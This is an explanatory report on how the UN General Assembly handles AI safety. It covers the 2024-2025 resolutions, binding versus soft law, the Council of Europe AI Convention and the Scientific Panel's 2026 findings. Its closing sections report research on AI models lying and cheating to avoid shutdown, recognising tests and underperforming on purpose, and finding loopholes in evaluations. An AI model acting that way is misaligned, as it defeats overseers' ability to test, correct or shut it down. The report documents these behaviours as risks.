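# AI safety at the UN General Assembly: from scientific reports to diplomatic commitments

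## The UN bodies that discuss AI and how the subject reached them

States at the United Nations (UN) discuss artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in the General Assembly, where all 193 members have a vote. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Assembly adopted four texts on civilian AI. The United States led the first and China the second. The third was the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy. The fourth created a panel of 40 experts who report on AI every year and an annual meeting where governments hear the report.

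AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from AI systems, is one part of this work. The harm can come from malfunction, as when a system fails at a task people depend on; from misuse, as when someone uses a system to break into a hospital's network; or from loss of control, when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. UN texts use the word "safe" more loosely, and most of them give at least as much space to economic development and access to the technology.

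### The Assembly, its committees and the Security Council

The UN Charter of 1945 established the General Assembly, where each state has one vote regardless of size. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, questions on a few subjects, such as peace and security or the budget, need a two-thirds majority, and the rest need a simple majority. In practice, the Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, without a vote, after states have negotiated the wording. Consensus shows that no state objected strongly enough to force a vote, but not that every state strongly supports the text.

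The Assembly decides the UN's budget and can set up its own bodies, but it can only make recommendations to states. These are not legally binding, though they "carry the weight of world opinion", according to *The General Assembly*, a page on the Norwegian government's site Norway.no.

Because the agenda is long, the Assembly sends most items to six Main Committees. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, the Second economic and financial matters, and the Third human rights and social questions. All 193 member states sit on every committee. One or more sponsoring states circulate a draft resolution and negotiate over it in informal meetings. States cannot take decisions at those meetings, and UN News' *Here's what happens at the UN General Assembly* (2018) notes that the meetings generally have no translation. The committee decides on the draft at a formal meeting,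 by consensus or by a majority of the members present and voting. It then recommends the draft to the full Assembly, or plenary, which makes the final decision. Since the same states sit in both, a government that lost in committee has little reason to expect a different result in plenary.

Some drafts skip the committee stage, as the main AI texts did. The resolutions of July 2024 and August 2025 both carry the note "without reference to a Main Committee", and the United States introduced its March 2024 text directly in plenary. Diplomats refer to these texts by session and resolution number, so 78/265 is resolution 265 of the Assembly's 78th session, which opened in September 2023.

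The Security Council is much smaller, with 15 members. It can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a decision. While the Council is dealing with a dispute, Article 12 of the Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on it unless the Council asks for them. The encyclopedia article *The General Assembly* traces this rule to the founders' wish to keep smaller states from outvoting the great powers in a crisis. Since 1950 the Assembly has claimed the right to act when a veto blocks the Council, but it can only make recommendations.

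The veto matters a great deal for AI because companies in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, as UN News' *AI explained* points out, and both states are permanent members. Either can block a binding Council decision on AI. The Council has still debated the subject, and Kara (2025), in *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA*, describes an open debate around the Assembly's September 2025 session in which speakers focused on warfare, disinformation and surveillance.

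### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

Secretary-General António Guterres, who heads the UN's staff, proposed an advisory group on AI in 2020 and convened it in October 2023. While the group was still working, the United States submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which became resolution 78/265. The draft of 11 March 2024 lists 55 sponsors, not including China. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March. Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reports that more than 120 other states backed it. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* gives 123 co-sponsors, including China.

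The Assembly asked states to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to support the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims for ending poverty and protecting the planet that it had set in 2015. It also asked them to narrow the gap between countries with and without the technology. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* records that the American representative said when introducing the text that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us".

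A long list of adjectives defines "safe, secure and trustworthy", including human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy preserving and oriented to sustainable development. "Reliable" is the closest to an engineer's idea of safety. The preamble mentions accidents and malicious actors, but at the very end of a sentence about setbacks to development, wider digital divides and discrimination. The text does not mention loss of control by name. The closest it comes is a clause in favour of human oversight, with the review of automated decisions as its example.

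In the operative part of the resolution, the Assembly encouraged states to support testing of AI systems for risks before deployment, channels for users and outsiders to report faults and incidents, and monitoring of risks throughout a system's life. It also called on states to stop using systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", which is about as close to a prohibition as the text comes. The list containing these measures has 17 items. By a generous count, six concern safety in the sense of preventing accidents, misuse or loss of control. The others deal with matters such as copyright, linguistic diversity, labour markets and the gender gap in access.

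China followed on 1 July 2024 with UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. In UN usage, "capacity-building" means providing the training, equipment, money and expertise that a country needs before it can use or develop a technology. The Assembly asked richer states to share these with poorer ones, and asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries. More than 140 states sponsored the text, and there was again no vote, according to the Assembly's record. The resolution covers risk only briefly, in half a sentence of the preamble, a passing aim of minimising risks, and advice to weigh them before scaling up open-source AI.

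ABC News took the two resolutions as a sign that the United States and China could cooperate, and each country did back the other's text. But according to the same wire report, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, thanked the Americans for their part in the negotiations and then attacked a US Treasury rule, proposed ten days earlier, that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He contrasted the rule with the Chinese resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that also appears in the American resolution of March. Both governments had accepted this wording twice in under four months without settling their dispute over investment.

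Both resolutions also leave out military AI. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, objected to this in *UN*, its statement on the American text. It argued that nobody has a standard for telling civilian from military systems, least of all for systems that serve both uses, and that the demand for safe AI applies to armies at least as much as to anyone else. The objection seems strongest where safety is at stake. Technical training for developing countries can stay civilian fairly easily, but a model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to both banks and armies. States have since dealt with military AI in separate texts, including the UN General Assembly's draft resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*.

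### From the advisory body to the Scientific Panel

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members from 33 countries advised the Secretary-General in a personal capacity, finished its work in September 2024. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) sets out what most of them could agree on. The advisers checked which states had joined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the declaration of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The report's best-known finding is that seven states were party to all of these initiatives and 118 to none. Of Africa's 54 states, 48 had joined none, while all 29 in the UN's Western European and Others group had joined at least one.

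That count largely explains the emphasis of the Assembly's texts. The 118 are a majority of the membership. A government that can neither build advanced AI nor easily buy it has good reason to ask for access first and safety rules second, and its vote in the Assembly counts as much as that of the United States. A text on safety alone would probably have struggled to attract 120 sponsors.

The advisers made seven recommendations:

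- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue between governments, twice a year
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network of training centres
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

They cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, as a precedent for the panel. They wanted the panel and the dialogue to work together somewhat as the IPCC and the UN's climate conferences do. They observed that the bodies that write technical standards have no agreed definition of "safety". They also held back from what they called "harder functions", such as monitoring, verification and enforcement, arguing that large new institutions are difficult to build but that the calculation might change "if or when risks become more acute".

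The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) announced the report three days before world leaders took up its first two recommendations. At the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024, they adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The Compact covers far more than AI, and its opening passage refers to closing "all digital divides" before any mention of risk. Its main consequence for AI was that member states decided to set up a scientific panel and begin a global dialogue on how to govern the technology.

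Before the Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus, Russia, with Iran, North Korea, Syria and others, proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty (United Nations, 2024). The Assembly voted not to consider the amendment, by 143 to 7 with 15 abstentions according to the Russian state agency TASS. Russia then let both texts pass without a vote but declared that it was distancing itself from the consensus. The reasons TASS quotes are about disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations, not AI.

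It took another eleven months to turn the Compact's two sentences of intent into institutions. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* begins with an informal consultation on 17 January 2025. Diplomats had a "zero draft", the first complete text for negotiation, by 19 March and had reached their fifth reading by 12 May. On 26 August the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), once more without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), and again excluded military AI from the remit. The Scientific Panel's 40 members write one annual report, which may not prescribe policy, and the Panel presents it to the Global Dialogue.

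Governments scaled back the advisers' design during the negotiations. The advisers had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year and to give governments a place to report serious AI incidents voluntarily. The Global Dialogue meets once a year, for at most two days, and the resolution makes no provision for incident reports. The dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" systems are the first of seven topics listed under that purpose, which also include human rights, open-source software and gaps in capacity.

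The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 that lists loss of control among the risks of AI, and the first full Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. In September, shortly before world leaders gathered in New York, Guterres said that countries should adopt shared principles and commitments on AI (dpa-AFX, 2026). Suppose the Panel later finds that operators cannot reliably shut down a certain class of AI system. It would present the finding and ministers would discuss it for up to two days, but the meeting could end without any government taking on a new obligation. What has to happen for a scientific finding to lead to a binding duty on states?

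## What makes an international commitment binding

A government becomes bound by a rule when it consents to the rule, normally by joining a treaty, or when a body with authority over that government imposes it. A scientific finding creates no duty until one of these happens.

A commitment is binding if breaking it violates international law, rather than having only political consequences. Suppose a government promises to test powerful AI systems before their release and then does not. If the promise is in a treaty in force, the other parties can demand that the government honour it and repair any damage. If the promise is in a summit declaration, they can only complain or retaliate in ways that were already lawful, such as cancelling a visit. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) points out that a declaration and a treaty with the same content are still very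 different legal instruments.

### Where legal duties come from

Most binding duties come from treaties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs. Whether an agreement is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to create legal duties, not on its title, and states have called their treaties conventions, covenants, protocols and pacts. According to Abbott and colleagues, lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, so governments that want no legal duties take care to make that clear. The states behind the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty.

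A treaty usually binds a state only after several steps. Negotiators agree on a text and governments sign it, but for most major treaties a signature only shows that the government intends to join. The state consents later by ratifying, in many countries after a vote in parliament, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified. Until then, a signatory's main duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by announcing that it will not join. Once the treaty is in force, the parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. States that have not joined have no duties under the treaty, so an AI treaty without the United States and China would not bind the two governments whose companies develop most of the advanced models.

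Customary international law can bind a state that has not signed a treaty. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and a state can escape the rule only if it objected consistently while the rule was forming. Governments have had only a few years to develop a practice on advanced AI, so it is hard to point to a customary rule specific to AI. Older rules still apply. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in 1949 that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. If a government knew that a company in its territory was running an AI system that attacked foreign power grids, and did nothing, the targeted states could invoke that rule, although states disagree about how far it extends to computer networks.

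The Security Council can impose duties without asking each state for fresh consent, because every state that joins the UN agrees, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, members' Charter obligations override any conflicting treaty. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Much of what the Council adopts is weaker. It usually creates a duty when it "decides" something, but is usually only making a recommendation when it "calls upon" states to act.

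Under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the General Assembly can discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, including disarmament, but can only make recommendations on it. Article 13 also lets it start studies and make recommendations to encourage the development of international law.

The exception is Article 17 of the UN Charter, under which the Assembly divides the UN's budget among the members, who then legally owe their shares. In the early 1960s France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping that they opposed, and in 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the Assembly could charge members for these costs. Under Article 19, a member that falls two years behind can lose its Assembly vote. The Assembly could therefore require all 193 members to help pay for the Scientific Panel, including any that dislike its conclusions, but not to act on its report.

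### Binding but vague, nonbinding but precise

A commitment can be binding, strict, detailed or enforced without having the other three qualities, though people often say "binding" when they mean one of the others. Abbott and colleagues separate these qualities by rating international arrangements on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states. Precision is how exactly the rule specifies what states must do. Delegation is how far states have authorised third parties, such as courts or international agencies, to interpret and carry out the rule or to settle disputes over it. Arrangements that score high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation, count as "hard" law, and weaker combinations count as "soft" law, though some lawyers use "soft law" only for nonbinding texts.

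A treaty can be binding without being precise. In the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, states accepted binding duties but expressed most of them in general language. Two years later they added detailed rules in the Montreal Protocol. Abbott and colleagues score both treaties high on obligation, but only the Protocol high on precision. Agenda 21, the plan for sustainable development that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is very detailed but deliberately nonbinding.

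A duty can also be so vague that it barely binds. In a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement, the parties undertook to "provide for high labor standards". Abbott and colleagues observe that some treaty provisions are too vague for anyone to judge meaningfully whether a state has complied, which casts doubt on their legal force. In such extreme cases, precision and obligation are no longer independent scales, because the lack of precision weakens the obligation.

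Greater precision does not make a rule stricter. The same article gives an example from driving. A sign that tells people to drive slowly may slow them down more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if most of them would have driven at 50 anyway. Similarly, an AI rule might require developers to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Officials could easily check compliance, but the rule would not require any tests if they set the threshold above what any developer uses.

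Vague wording matters less when a court can interpret it. The Sherman Act, the broadly worded statute on which United States competition law rests, works because courts have spent more than a century deciding what it covers. Few international agreements come with such a court, and where nobody else has the authority to interpret a vague rule, the governments that are supposed to obey it interpret it themselves.

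Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can ask whether legal rules improve it. The consequences of a breach therefore need a fourth scale. A state harmed by a breach can claim reparation and, within limits, take countermeasures, such as withdrawing an equivalent trade concession. It can bring a case before the International Court of Justice only if both sides have accepted the court's jurisdiction, so many binding duties can't be enforced in court. Ignoring a nonbinding standard can also have serious consequences. International agencies can withhold assistance or membership rights from governments that disregard their norms, and a country that exports advanced chips could refuse to sell them to buyers that ignore a voluntary AI safety standard.

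Governments often choose softer forms on purpose. Abbott and colleagues cite a companion article from the same year, in which Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that such forms may best accommodate states with different interests. Soft commitments are generally easier to agree on, restrict governments less, and leave room for revision when the facts are uncertain. Room for revision seems especially relevant to AI, where a technical limit could be obsolete before parliaments had ratified it. But a government can also abandon a soft commitment just when others have come to rely on it. Guzman and Meyer (2010) note in *International Soft Law* that scholars have not reached a consensus about soft law, even though the concept has existed for years.

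### Outer space: from declaration to treaty

Assembly recommendations sometimes become law. The standard example is outer space. In December 1963, six years after the first satellite, the Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for the use of space. Under these principles, no state could claim the Moon or any other part of space as its territory. Each state was responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it had to authorise and continually supervise. The declaration was not legally binding because it was an Assembly resolution, but the American and Soviet delegates both said that their governments would respect it.

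Negotiators then put most of the principles into a treaty, often in nearly the same words, and added others, including a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The Assembly commended the text in December 1966. Governments began signing it on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force on 10 October, once at least five states, including the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, had ratified it.

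Some lawyers thought the declaration had been law since 1963. Customary law normally takes years of practice to form, but they argued that a unanimous vote could show at once what states accepted as law. Abbott and colleagues list this idea of "instant custom" among the innovative arguments for giving soft texts legal effect, and say the legal implications of such texts are hotly contested. The 1967 treaty does not refute the argument, since states often write treaties to confirm rules they already accept. But the governments evidently thought a ratified text would add something to the declaration.

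The UN's 1963 principles on outer space led to a treaty, which is encouraging for people who hope its AI resolutions will too, but the starting points differ. In 1963 only two states could do much in space, each had reason to fear what the other might do there, and hardly any private companies stood to lose from a rule. The drafters had also written the principles as legal duties that a treaty could reuse. Like those principles, the AI resolutions of 2024 passed without a vote, but they mostly encourage rather than oblige, so a treaty drafter could reuse few of their sentences. The most promising model for AI is probably the space rule on private companies. Governments accepted responsibility for supervising those companies even though they could not foresee what the companies would do in space.

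### Resolution 1540: duties without a treaty

The Security Council can bind states faster, by adopting a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. Early in 2004, the public learned that a network around the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Existing treaties on weapons of mass destruction dealt mainly with governments, and some states had never joined them. On 28 April 2004, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. It requires every state to refuse support to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and control the relevant materials within their territory and at their borders.

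These duties applied to all UN members at once, including those that would never have ratified a treaty with the same content. The resolution is weaker on the other scales. Governments must adopt "appropriate effective" laws, but they decide for themselves what that means. A committee reviews their reports but cannot inspect, and a state that breaks the rules faces no automatic penalty. In the debate before the vote, several governments objected that fifteen states should not legislate for the rest. The objection had merit because, unlike with a treaty, states could not choose to stay out.

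Resolution 1540 already covers one form of AI misuse. It requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons, whatever tools they use, so these laws would apply to a terrorist group that used an AI model for help. The resolution does not clearly require governments to control the model itself.

A similar resolution on AI itself would need the United States and China at least to abstain. They might well agree to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, who threaten both of them, but limits on their own development would be much harder for them to accept. Resolution 1540 did not raise this problem for the five permanent members because it did not limit their own nuclear arsenals.

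### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

States have also negotiated one treaty on AI in general, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU). The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 to its members, the EU, and the non-member states that had helped negotiate it, including Canada, Japan and the United States. Other states can join only once the Convention is in force, and only if every party agrees to invite them. China took no part in the negotiations, so any single party could keep it out.

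Parties must take measures to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include rules on transparency, privacy and accountability for harm, and a way for people to complain when an AI system has violated their rights. Article 16, the provision closest to AI safety, requires each party to adopt measures to identify, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems, and to require tests before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban.

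Article 16 covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An AI system that escaped human control and killed people would clearly affect the right to life, so a government could read the article as covering loss of control, but it has no specific duty to look for that danger. Article 12, on reliability, is weaker still. Parties take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliable systems, and these "could include" requirements for quality and security, so it would be hard to prove that any government had broken the article. The cybersecurity news site SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as saying that the broad wording and caveats of the Convention's principles and obligations raise "serious questions about their legal certainty and effective enforceability".

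The exceptions narrow the duties further:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on an international law blog, calls this a blanket exemption. Strictly, the exception assumes that such activities respect international law and democratic institutions, but states owed that much already.
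- **National defence.** The Convention does not apply to it at all.
- **Research and development.** Systems not yet available for use fall outside the Convention, unless developers test them in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developers may work with an advanced model for months before releasing it, so this exception could cover a good part of the period when safety problems first appear. Parties must still, "as appropriate", exchange information about risks that arise in research.
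- **Private actors.** Parties must apply the Convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, which includes most development of advanced AI, a party must "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the Convention's purpose, and it chooses the means.

Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* connects the treaty's treatment of public and private actors with the setting in which states negotiated it. Opinio Juris warns that unclear duties for the private sector could undermine the Convention's whole aim, because companies develop and deploy so much AI. The declarations on this point already differ. Norway will apply the Convention's principles and obligations directly to private actors, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

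The parties meet in a conference that can make recommendations, but no court supervises them. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must set up its own independent body to oversee compliance at home. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

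As of late 2026, the Convention had not entered into force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories on 23 October 2026: fifteen Council of Europe members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The Convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. The few recent items on the Council of Europe's treaty website on 2 December included no further ratification. If the four remaining ratifications arrived before the end of December, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

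The AI Convention's drafters called it a framework because states can add more specific agreements later, as they did with the ozone treaties. For now, the Convention itself does not bind anyone to its main duties.

### Six AI texts compared

The table below scores six texts on obligation, precision, delegation and the consequences of a breach. The scores are judgements of each text's effect on the governments or companies it addresses. The summit declaration is from Bletchley Park in 2023. The US-China announcement of September 2026 concerns a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

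The EU AI Act is included for contrast, as the domestic law of a union of states. It is the only one of the six to score high on every criterion, which was possible because EU members had already given common institutions the power to make and enforce law. It still excludes military and national security uses, and some of its duties do not apply yet.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Consequences of a breach |
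|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/325 (2025) | Low: it can only recommend action to states, though UN bodies must follow it | Medium: exact about the Panel's size and reports, with no rules for AI systems | Low: the Panel assesses evidence but cannot interpret rules or inspect | None: states have no duty under it to breach |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Low: a political agreement that no state ratifies | Low: mostly broad aims | Low: the bodies that grew out of it have no authority over states | Low: criticism from other governments |
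| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Low: a political statement | Low: shared concerns and general intentions | None: no body has authority to apply it | Low: embarrassment at later summits |
| Framework Convention on AI (2024) | High once in force: a treaty that states ratify | Low: many duties apply only "as appropriate" | Low: the conference of parties can only recommend | Low: negotiation between parties, with any penalties left to domestic law |
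| US-China announcement (2026) | Low: each government issued its own account of a political understanding | Low: it provides for contacts, with no rules for AI systems | None: the two governments manage the contacts themselves | Low: either side can stop taking part, at a political cost |
| EU AI Act (2024) | High: it applies directly in all 27 member states | High: detailed duties, including a numerical computing threshold for some models | High: regulators apply it and EU courts have the last word | High: fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the gravest breaches |

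## Who writes the scientific reports and what they say about safety

The UN's Scientific Panel cannot bind any government, so its influence depends on whether governments believe what its members write. In 2026 it published a Preliminary Report on AI as a whole and a shorter brief on the danger of losing control of AI systems. A different group of experts writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and covers much of the same evidence. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the Panel.

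### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement of existing evidence, made by experts for decision-makers. Suppose ministers want to know whether AI models help amateurs make biological weapons. Researchers could do new research by recruiting volunteers and measuring how far they get with and without a model. Assessors would instead collect all such experiments, judge the quality of each, and state what they show together, where they conflict and what nobody has measured. An adviser would go further and recommend restricting certain models, and a regulator could order companies to comply.

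According to its *FAQ*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI synthesises and analyses existing research, and does not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. UN News (2026) calls the role "scientific rather than regulatory". The UN's High-level Advisory Body was responsible for advice on AI, which is why its final report of 2024 contained seven recommendations.

Governments have used this kind of body for decades. The United Nations University (2025) places the Panel among many "scientific consensus mechanisms", some much more formal than others, on subjects such as nuclear energy, biodiversity and climate change. In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative interpreted the Panel's draft mandate, while diplomats were still negotiating it, to mean that the Panel's work should be "objective and technocratic rather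 than political or value-laden".

Somebody has to choose which questions the experts assess. Choosing between job losses and loss of control over AI, for example, depends on what people care about as well as on evidence. Experts can judge every study fairly and still disagree about which ones governments most need to hear about.

### How the Scientific Panel works

The Secretary-General held an open call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. He recommended 40 of them after considering governments' nominations. The General Assembly appointed the 40 to three-year terms in February 2026, by a vote rather than by consensus. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

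Under resolution 79/325, no more than two Panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as an employer. The Preliminary Report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) lists members of 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other 34 countries have one. Americans and Chinese hold only four of the 40 seats, although companies in those two countries dominate the field. The Panel probably has less inside knowledge of how companies build and test advanced models as a result, but governments without an AI industry have more reason to trust its findings. Guterres said that the Panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

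The members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers. They must disclose financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. This is a fairly weak protection, because colleagues learn about an interest but the interest remains, and some members come from the private sector. A sceptic might also expect Bengio to rate the dangers of current AI designs highly, because he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit organisation that works on safer ones.

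Besides its annual report, the Panel can publish thematic briefs on any issue it chooses, update the General Assembly up to twice a year, form working groups and consult outside experts. The exclusion of military AI from its mandate can be awkward. The September brief, for example, concerns AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers. The Panel can assess this as an accident in a company's tests, but assessing the same ability as a weapon would exceed its mandate.

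The reports must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase UN bodies borrowed from the IPCC, which means the Panel should help governments decide without telling them what to decide. A secretariat in the UN's technology office supports the members but does not direct their scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Governments do not approve the findings either, although they do approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Ressa described the Panel as accountable "to evidence rather than to politics or profit" in a briefing for member states, according to a UN transcript.

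### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 commissioned a report on the state of the science and asked Bengio to lead it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) puts the number of governments behind the report at 33, which seems to include the EU, the OECD and the UN. Civil-society groups and AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reviewed drafts.

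| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A General Assembly resolution, adopted by all 193 member states without a vote | A decision by the governments at the Bletchley Park summit |
| Authors | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years | More than 100 experts, with Bengio as chair |
| Role of governments | They can nominate candidates, and they vote on the whole list of members; they do not approve the text | They nominate an advisory group that comments on drafts; the chair and the writers decide on the text |
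| Scope | The opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, including development and human rights | General-purpose AI: what it can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Latest edition | Preliminary Report, July 2026; the first comprehensive report is due in 2027 | Second edition, February 2026 |

The International AI Safety Report can cover safety in more depth than the Panel, which has a wider mandate and a smaller team. But a government that took no part in the Bletchley process could dismiss the report as the product of other countries' summit. It would find the Panel harder to dismiss because the whole General Assembly created it.

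The February edition concludes that existing systems are not yet capable enough to cause a full loss of control, although they are getting better at the skills involved, according to a summary by the AI Governance Tracker, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some find loopholes in evaluations. AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, with little human oversight. Developers have techniques that make agents fail less often, but they still fail too often for high-stakes work. Asked at a discussion of the report on 20 February what had changed since 2025, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work for extended periods, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

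Bengio leads both projects and both rely on much the same studies, so their agreement does not count as two independent results. If 40 UN experts and 100 others both warn that models can recognise tests, the warning may look better supported than it is. The overlap was also useful, because the Panel had less than four months between its first meeting and its first report and could hardly have covered the field in that time without earlier assessments to build on.

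### The Preliminary Report of July 2026

The Panel's Preliminary Report groups its findings into seven domains: AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, individual autonomy and child safety; and management, governance and reliability. Safety findings appear in several domains, and none of the seven is about safety alone.

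The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers such a broad subject that accounts of its main point differ. The report's official page gives the central warning as safeguards failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Next Web (2026) saw concentration as the central worry, noting that the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers.

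#### Speed and measurement

The Scientific Panel supports its claim about pace with test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that researchers designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, it rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

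The Panel explains that these scores are imperfect evidence. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, which makes it look more capable than it is. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the test can no longer show which is better or measure further progress. The scores can therefore overstate capability or understate progress, and they do not show which error is larger.

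Other problems with measurement bear directly on safety:

- **Companies largely test themselves.** Developers design most of the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Some developers hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set the threshold themselves and nobody outside verifies it. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors test.
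- **Models can mislead their testers.** The Panel says that researchers increasingly observe deception in practice, including cases where models lied and cheated to avoid a shutdown.
- **Models may recognise a test.** A model that can do this could perform worse on purpose when testers check for dangerous abilities. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when their software detected an emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, though, whereas an AI model might develop the behaviour without anyone intending it.
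- **Agents are harder to test than chatbots.** Testers have few good methods for systems that carry out long tasks with tools, and several agents working together can fail in ways that a single agent would not.

The Panel lists three partial remedies. First, testers can replace fixed lists of questions with changing, realistic tasks, though these cost more to build. Second, researchers can study what happens inside a model, for example by training a second program to detect dishonesty from the model's internal activity. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the company gives them much deeper access than usual. Third, companies and regulators can keep monitoring systems after release and collect reports of incidents.

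#### Control and misuse

The Panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel adds that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. This does not show that a disaster is likely, but even a willing developer cannot currently give a government proof that its systems will stay under control.

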